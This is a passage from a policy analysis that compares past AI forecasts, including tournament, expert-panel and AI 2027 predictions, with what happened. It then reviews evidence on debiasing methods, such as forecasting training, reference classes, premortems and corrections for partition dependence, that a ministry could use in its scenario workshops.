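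Comparing more forecasts with events gives a clearer picture of their accuracy if the forecasts concern separate developments. Forecasts of scores on ten AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) may provide little more evidence than a forecast for one, because a single advance in training can raise all ten scores. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known) among the field's main weaknesses.

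Planners can be judged only on what they could have known, so the best sign that they should have given a scenario more weight is that other people with the same information did so at the time.

### Forecasts made in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament whose forecasts can be compared with events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people forecast risks to humanity in four stages. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts in a relevant field, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

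When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
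| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor between the ratio in a single row and about 65, the product of the last column. The factor would be about 65 if the outcomes were independent, but language models improved at all four tasks for largely the same reasons. Even the low end shows that a higher estimate was reasonable in 2022, because people with much the same information made one.

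Forecasters underestimated progress in some technologies and overestimated it in others, so a general reluctance to imagine change can't explain all their errors. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

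Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Expecting continuity therefore worked well on most subjects but badly on AI, and its success on those other subjects may be why experienced people keep doing it.

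People's accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Correctly forecasting the benchmark scores is therefore no reason to put more trust in someone's view of whether AI will escape human control or one company will dominate it.

### The expert panel and the surveys of researchers

Newer forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In October 2026, panel member Benjamin Todd scored several LEAP forecasts along with other forecasts. In the table, "Todd" marks his own forecasts, which were more optimistic about AI than most.

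| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
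| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected AI to take five years to reach a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached almost immediately. The task-length forecast was much more accurate, but the panel made it in April and May 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours, and AI had already made most of the expected gain before the survey closed.

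In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that two habits of thought made these forecasts too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent. This second mistake is close to exponential growth bias, and Todd says that correcting both mistakes improved later forecasts. One forecaster's recollection is weak evidence of what drove a whole panel, but it is an expert's first-hand account of the error.

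AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

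Revisions can also point to errors in forecasts that nobody can score yet. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it today, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that the earlier estimates were off. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 2047 date for machines doing every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before, and the 2116 date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, though 74 per cent of those who answered both times changed their answer by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

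These shifts in forecasts don't yet form a long run in one direction. The small group of researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had, if anything, moved their dates later, and the jump to earlier dates in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, which was significant new evidence.

### Money, use and the wider economy

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as AI's abilities, but they were more accurate about the economy as a whole. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment, and considers that forecast correct.

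In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier. This was an ordinary rise, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. A scenario in which AI had transformed the national economy by 2026 would therefore have been wrong. Modest growth now doesn't rule out a large effect later, since productivity gains from electricity took decades to arrive.

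A ministry that judged its past forecasts by productivity would correctly conclude that caution had served it well, while a cybersecurity agency that judged its own by what AI can do would correctly conclude that caution had served it poorly.

### The UK capability scale after six months

The capability scale in the Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios can also be checked against events. A score of 1, the lower end of the plausible outcomes for 2030, means that AI supports scientific discovery but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own or keep learning after its release. In both scenarios with that score, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI remains poor at producing novel insights. At a score of 5, AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from its mistakes and produces breakthrough insights.

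In mathematics, AI passed the lower end within six months. According to Todd, it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by an analyst writing as djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

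As worded, the scale depends on whether AI can do such work autonomously, and in at least one case it did. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models, without human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption about which computing problems are hard.

Officials could reply that they meant breakthroughs in science generally, and that a proof is unusually easy to check. Their middle level, a score of 3, supports this reading. AI at that level far outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and mathematics, whereas the list for a score of 1 has optimisation in place of mathematics. Three of the set's five futures therefore include AI that excels at mathematics. But the other two now describe AI in 2030 that is worse at producing new mathematical ideas than AI was in November 2026. Testing a policy against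 those two as written means testing it against weaker AI than already exists.

Much of the top level remains unmet. Success at mathematics doesn't show that AI can outperform experts at nearly everything, including negotiation, management and setting goals, or that it keeps learning from its mistakes once people are using it. In the full story of Take-Off, the only future with a score of 5, AI also makes errors exceptionally rarely and pursues goals over any length of time. Even the middle level includes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, while the tasks that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate in METR's recent measurements are nearer to a working week.

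The upper end may be too slow in another respect, because the Take-Off scenario reaches its full capability only in 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). These forecasters are at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and many people think their timelines are far too short. Still, one might have expected scenarios meant to stretch policymakers to include such AI arriving before 2028, since serious forecasters consider that about as likely as not.

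The error about mathematics can be explained without bias, since hardly anyone in the field had foreseen the autumn's results. But the officials were setting the lower bound of a four-year range rather than a best guess, and such a bound should hold for longer than six months. They had tried to allow for progress by placing it well above the systems of June 2026.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

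Plenty of people have also expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small public record of bold predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
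- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The fifth, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, so a high failure rate among them is weak evidence about forecasters in general. How far off a forecast's timing was also matters. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well. But radiologists were still at work five years after the date in Hinton's forecast.

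*AI 2027* allows a more detailed check because it includes so many dates and numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the story was faster than their central expectation from the start. Early in 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, a rate at which twelve months of the story would take more than eighteen months.

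The average conceals large differences:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

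Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected the best score on the same software benchmark to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions gives 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and the project did not want one topic to dominate. The forecasters were also grading their own work, though they published their calculations and reported several unfavourable results. In August 2026 they regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

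The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions since it published *AI 2027*. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to that scenario, the project's dates for a superhuman coder moved later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

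The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. So even the people best known for imagining fast progress may have given too little weight to this kind of acceleration.

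Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they have changed their minds too quickly. METR's estimate concerns how far AI has automated AI research, not the next step, from excellent AI researchers to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect a slower path mostly doubt that next step, because data on other kinds of work may be hard to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

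In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score to extra computing power and organisational investment.

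Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October account is better evidence about the period it covers, because it rests on measurements while the interview rests on a judgement. But the situation may have changed since then, and laboratories may differ, so Anthropic could have sped up while Google had not.

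### How concentrated AI has become

Several forecasts overestimated how far the leading AI developer would pull ahead. *AI 2027* depicted one company with rivals three to nine months behind, but its team estimated early in 2026 that the actual lead among the top American companies was zero to two months. The team had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but in August saw no sign that it had.

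Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, contains a similar mistake, the prediction that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds this one clearly wrong, three on track, and four undecided or too early to judge.

Chinese open models spread instead, including among American firms that could afford the alternatives. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives complained that start-ups and large companies alike were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives their examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.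 The chairs consider the trend a security risk and so have a reason to stress it, and three examples don't show how common it is. But even in Open Frontier, the UK scenario with the widest access, Chinese systems become the default only outside the United States and Europe.

The August regrading of *AI 2027* cites an analysis that put China's lag behind the United States in AI at about four months. Its authors suspect that the true gap is larger, because a four-month lag would imply that China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which they doubted. In the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, open models lag by around 18 months. Comparisons of released models also exclude models that laboratories keep for their own use.

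AI revenue is more concentrated than the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, and the largest AI company earned far more than *AI 2027* had allowed for. If customers pay extra for the best system, a firm can collect most of the revenue even when its competitors are only a few months behind. The Government Office for Science predicted a concentrated market for the most advanced AI, with less advanced models widely available.

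Events so far have not supported the idea that a single leader will pull too far ahead for anyone to catch, so a planner who gave this a low probability has not been shown wrong. But a short lag is reassuring only while progress continues at its present speed. If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind has half the leader's capability. If the leader's own AI cut the doubling time to one month, and the rival stayed four months behind, the leader's system would be sixteen times as capable as the rival's.

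## Correcting participants' judgements

AI experts have often underestimated AI, and the ministry's officials may do the same if they start from the systems they use at work. The ministry could change its scenarios, or it could keep its four stories and try to improve how officials judge them, which psychologists call debiasing. Psychologists have tested many debiasing methods, but mostly on questions whose answers were known immediately or within months.

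### Forecasting training

The largest tests come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The team randomly chose some of them to receive training. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and what happened. The team's version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it doesn't (0.9² + 0.9²).

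*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. The training never took more than about an hour.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains are consistent but modest. Chang and colleagues summarise them as 6 to 11 per cent, although the second year's figure was 12. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 54 per cent chance would improve their score from 0.42 to 0.39 by giving it 56 per cent instead.

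In the first year the team compared two courses. Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more futures, question their assumptions, identify causes and make their probabilities add up. Scenario training closely resembled the training intelligence analysts already received, and it is closer than probability training to what happens in a scenario workshop.

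Chang and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two courses. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, analysed data from the same year and found probability training better (p = 0.026), though scenario training still beat no training. The results probably differ because Chang and colleagues looked at individuals who had tried more than 30 questions, while Mellers and colleagues also included people who worked in teams or saw other people's forecasts. Among team members forecasting in the last week of a question, those with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of those with no training, while those with probability training scored 0.19.

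Scenario training also warned people against predicting too much change. That is good advice for most questions about the next three months, but it could do harm where change is fast. Suppose the warning leads an official to lower their estimate of the chance of some change from 30 to 20 per cent. On questions where such changes happen 10 per cent of the time, the official's average score improves from 0.26 to 0.20. Where they happen 60 per cent of the time, it worsens from 0.66 to 0.80. We can't tell from the tournament how much the warning contributed, because everyone who took scenario training also got its other lessons. For AI, the advice to extend trends looks safer, since the trend already includes rapid growth, but it wouldn't help with a sudden break. From the third year, the training also covered "wildcards". In the fourth year, forecasters who cited wildcards as a reason were not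 significantly more or less accurate.

Researchers now disagree about whether the training made anyone a better forecaster. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so they could look skilled by picking easy questions and waiting. In the first year, untrained individuals scored 0.44 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.31 on those from its last (lower is better). In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model meant to separate ability from such choices. Mellers writes in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that they concluded training and teamwork had harmed ability.

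Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of the skill. The original study also adjusted for question difficulty, and training still helped after adjusting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment in which everybody answers the same questions in the same period. That test would be more relevant to a ministry, because its officials can't skip the question of what AI will do by 2036 or wait until 2035 to answer it.

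Participants also can't learn from their mistakes in time. The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Chang and colleagues think lasting improvement probably requires repeated practice and feedback. Officials could practise on AI questions that resolve within a year, though accuracy on short-run questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

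### Reference classes

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which lessons they had used. Forecasts that relied on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no lesson ticked (lower is better). But the forecasters chose when to use reference classes, and may have done so mainly on questions with obvious precedents, which were probably easier.

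Planners of large building projects use a more formal version. Borchardt, Kamzabek and Lovallo (2022), in *Behavioral strategy in the wild*, set it out in five steps:

1. Choose enough comparable past projects.
2. Find the spread of their results.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new project.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, as a correlation between 0 (not at all) and 1 (perfectly).
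5. Move the estimate towards the average of the past projects, further if the correlation is low.

In their example, planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion.

Britain has required this method for large infrastructure projects since 2003. Average cost overruns were 38 per cent before the requirement and 5 per cent among 39 large projects planned and delivered under it. Borchardt and colleagues rightly make no causal claim. Other practices may have improved over the same period, and a larger budget makes an overrun less likely even if the project costs the same.

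For AI, the method can make a cautious group more cautious. Suppose an official expects half of the country's firms to depend on AI within 5 years, and earlier technologies took 20 years on average to get that far. If the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.6 × (5 − 20), or 11 years. If the correlation is 0.2, it is 17 years. The correction improves the estimate if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but makes it worse if AI spreads as quickly as ChatGPT did. Nobody has enough past cases to know the correlation.

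The choice of reference class matters even for ordinary questions. Chang and colleagues calculate the base rates a neutral observer might have used in 2003 to judge whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4 per cent of countries had nuclear weapons, and 13 per cent had nuclear, chemical or biological ones, as did 17 per cent of Middle Eastern countries. All three rates were far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports, so any of the classes would have helped. A group debating whether the chance of fast AI progress is 10 or 40 per cent needs a more precise base rate.

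A reference class often gives a yearly rate, which officials must convert into a chance over several years. If breaks of a certain kind have happened in 3 per cent of years, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Averaging the yearly chances would give 3 per cent, and adding them would give 30. The facilitator can prevent both errors by doing the calculation for the group.

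### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

An official can also correct an estimate by considering the opposite, which means asking why their first judgement might be wrong. This should help with anchoring if people who start from a low figure mostly recall facts that fit it. In an experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a high or a low price. The suggested price had much less influence on experts who first had to think of arguments against it.

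The ministry's facilitator could mention how long a task AI can do today and then ask why next year's figure might be far higher. But listing many reasons for one outcome can make people overestimate its probability, as happened when Tetlock's experts considered the ways Canada might break up. Also asking why the figure might fall short of expectations would reduce that risk.

A premortem applies the same idea to a plan. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely, and everyone writes down reasons on their own. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The leader then strengthens the plan. At the ministry, the facilitator might say, "It is 2036 and our AI strategy was useless. Why?" Someone who fears a break that nobody else has thought of would at least get it onto the list.

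In *The premortem*, Collins finds the academic evidence thin. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had already happened produced about 30 per cent more reasons for it, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. Advocates often cite the experiment as showing that people became 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons.

Later studies tested premortems more directly. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a swine flu lockdown. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its drawbacks. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident.

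Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment is more relevant to scenario workshops. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners missed. Teams that held a premortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and an expert panel judged more of their other risks both creative and plausible. This is the best evidence that a premortem can uncover surprises, but the result may not carry over to AI governance, because engineers know much more about fuses than officials know about what AI will be like in ten years.

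Other results are mixed. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis on premortems, teams drawn from 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem, and took no longer. In the thesis's second experiment, with 72 people, the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between running a premortem and imagining the worst case. Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more inclined to blame outside causes. A ministry that runs one might similarly conclude that only foreign companies could make its strategy fail.

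### Bias courses and intelligence techniques

Many organisations simply teach staff about biases. In a review of earlier work, Chang and colleagues call this the cheapest approach and probably the least effective, because people can recognise a bias in theory and still not notice it in their own thinking.

A single session can do better if it includes practice. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a training video and a computer game that gave players feedback on their own biases. Both reduced bias on questionnaires, the game by about 30 per cent or more and the video by nearly 20 per cent, and much of the effect remained at least two months later. Anchoring was among the biases tested. But the questionnaires measured the errors that the training had taught people to avoid, not whether trained people made better forecasts, let alone forecasts about unprecedented events.

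The analysis of competing hypotheses, the best-known technique from intelligence agencies, did poorly in a direct test. An analyst using it lists rival explanations and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) found that analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups also judged a possibility more likely when the researchers split it into parts. The researchers then cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent and then averaging across analysts. They could calculate the correct answer to this task, which is not possible for questions about AI in 2036.

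Agencies and companies also use red teams, groups whose job is to attack a plan or an assumption. Borchardt and colleagues credit one with helping to prepare the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, in which the raiding team coped with a helicopter crash. A single success is weak evidence that red teams work, because failed operations may have had them too.

### Estimates before discussion

Facilitators often advise people to write down their estimates before they talk. If twelve officials estimate separately, some of their errors should cancel out in the average. In a discussion, they may all follow the first speaker. But people working alone can't share what they know. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams. The table gives the Brier scores of the forecasters who had no training.

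| | Alone, first week of a question | Team, first week | Alone, last week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Year 2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Teams did better in every comparison, so a ministry that banned discussion would probably make its judgements less accurate. The teams' advantage was larger in the last week, when members could share recent news about an event that was nearly settled. An official judging AI ten years ahead is in a position more like that of a forecaster in the first week. The teams had also received advice on criticising each other constructively. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed conversations among forecasting teams and found that teams were more accurate if they cooperated more or talked more explicitly in probabilities.

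None of this directly tests writing down estimates before discussing them. Borchardt and colleagues report that some private equity firms have adopted that order, and it is a sensible compromise. Each person writes down an estimate, explains it to the group and then makes a new one. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what people thought before others influenced them. It doesn't help if all twelve participants read the same misleading figure in the briefing paper.

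### Undoing partition dependence

Experience with real stakes doesn't remove the tendency to give each listed outcome an equal share of the probability. According to *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a review of the field, Sonnemann and colleagues had students trade bets on sports results for eight weeks. Traders paid more in total for a range of results when the researchers split it into two bets, even though the researchers told them how the results were divided for other groups. The difference lasted all eight weeks.

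A facilitator can expose the problem by asking participants about the same event under several partitions of the possible outcomes. The review describes an experiment in which Benjamin, Moore and Rabin did this for ten flips of a fair coin. The correct chance of exactly five heads is 24.6 per cent.

| Categories offered | Equal share | Average answer, 104 adults | Average answer, 308 students |
|---|---|---|---|
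| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 9% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 20% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 33% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Five heads, or any other number | 50% | 39.4% | 34.3% |

The adults' answers nearly doubled as the equal share rose. A facilitator who saw such a spread would know not to rely on any one figure. But averaging all four still gives about 31 per cent for the adults and 32 for the students, both well above the correct answer.

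Asking one person several versions of a question can also create new errors. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* models each answer as a mixture of the expert's underlying view, the influence of the partition and two anchors from their earlier answers. The ministry could give different versions to different officials, but with only twelve officials, each group would be tiny.

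A facilitator can also ask an official for the year by which fast progress is as likely as not to have arrived, instead of the probability that it arrives by 2036. The official then names a year for which both possibilities seem equally likely, so a pull towards equal probabilities doesn't change the answer. Other framing and anchoring effects could still distort it.

Clemen and Ulu's method, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, uses subtraction to remove the pull toward equal probabilities. Their model treats a judged probability as a weighted average of the probability the evidence supports and an equal share for each possible answer. Suppose an official gives each half the weight, and the facilitator asks a separate yes-or-no question about each of the ministry's four futures. Each question has two possible answers, so the equal share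 is 0.5 and adds 0.25 (half of 0.5) to every judgement. For the fast, concentrated future, where the evidence supports 0.32, the official's judgement is 0.16 + 0.25, or 0.41.

The facilitator also asks how likely fast progress is, whatever happens to access. The evidence supports 0.40, but the official halves this and adds 0.25, giving an answer of 0.45. If the facilitator subtracts the official's answer for one of the two fast futures from 0.45, the 0.25 cancels, leaving half the probability of the other.

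| Future | Judged alone | Its pair (fast or slow) | Pair minus the other future in it | Divided by 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and concentrated | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.29 = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Fast and dispersed | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.41 = 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Slow and concentrated | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.46 = 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Slow and dispersed | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.34 = 0.21 | 0.42 |

The four differences add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives exactly the probabilities the evidence supports. The facilitator doesn't need to know the strength of the pull beforehand. Rescaling the four original answers, which add up to 1.50, would have given the fast, concentrated future only 0.27.

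Real officials' answers are less exact. If the official in this example rounded 0.45 down to 0.40, the method would give the fast, dispersed future a probability below zero. Averaging many officials' answers before subtracting would reduce such errors. Clemen and Ulu call their evidence preliminary. According to the review, the corrected probabilities in their experiment showed little or no partition dependence. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

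The method also depends on the model being right. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes a different one, in which people raise each probability to a power λ and then rescale:

reported probability of *i* = *p*ᵢ^λ / (sum of *p*ⱼ^λ over all the categories *j*)

People report exactly what they believe when λ = 1, and their answers move towards equal shares as λ falls below 1. For the ministry's four boxes, λ = 0.5 gives the fast, concentrated future 0.29, almost the same as Clemen and Ulu's model with half weight on equal shares. The models differ more for unlikely futures. Asked a yes-or-no question about an event with a 1 per cent chance, the official would say about 9 per cent under the power model and 25.5 per cent under Clemen and Ulu's. Corrections are therefore least reliable for remote possibilities, such as a leader nobody can catch.

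The right remedy also depends on why people are partition dependent. A longer list should help if a short one makes officials forget possibilities. But if they lean towards giving every item on a list the same probability, a longer list only changes the direction of the error.

### Outside forecasts as a check

A group can't easily find an error that all its members share. The ministry could send its questions, with the same definitions and categories, to people who had no part in the workshop and compare their probabilities with its own. Outsiders would also have less reason to protect the ministry's policies, which matters because some biases come from what people want rather than from faulty reasoning (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2016, *Cognitive and motivational biases in decision and risk analysis*).

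Tetlock and colleagues report a rare test of long-range forecasting. Small groups of forecasters (13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997) judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (on the version of the scale where 1 is the worst score). Specialists in borders did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092). On both subjects, forecasters beat a rule that assumed the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known at the time.

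Long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and expertise sometimes helps, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to study things that change slowly. On AI, choosing outsiders for their general forecasting record could make the judgements worse, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI more than the experts did. Specialists aren't reliable either, as the expert panel's spring 2026 forecast of AI's programming scores showed.

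Outside forecasts can be informative and still err in one direction. *Forecasting Social Science* examined forecasts for social science projects, 66 of which had reported results. The average forecast predicted the measured effects quite well, but forecasters overestimated them on average. A ministry might therefore trust a panel's ranking of four policies more than its estimate of how much each would achieve.

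AI systems can serve as outside forecasters too. With little effort, the ministry can put the same question to several models, using many wordings and ways of dividing up the possible outcomes, to see more easily how much the answer depends on these choices. But models learn from human writing and may reproduce its anchors. If a model has been exposed to the expert panel's forecasts, its agreement with the panel adds little evidence that the panel is right. As with people, accurate forecasts over a few months wouldn't show that a model can forecast the next ten years.

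When an outside panel disagrees with the ministry, the reason for the disagreement matters more than its size. Suppose the ministry gives fast progress a 10 per cent chance and the panel gives it 35 per cent. If both know the same facts and differ only through random error, averaging the two figures makes sense. If the panel knows of recent results that the officials haven't seen, the officials should move most of the way towards the panel's figure. If the two groups have defined "fast" differently, neither needs to change its estimate.

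### How the methods compare

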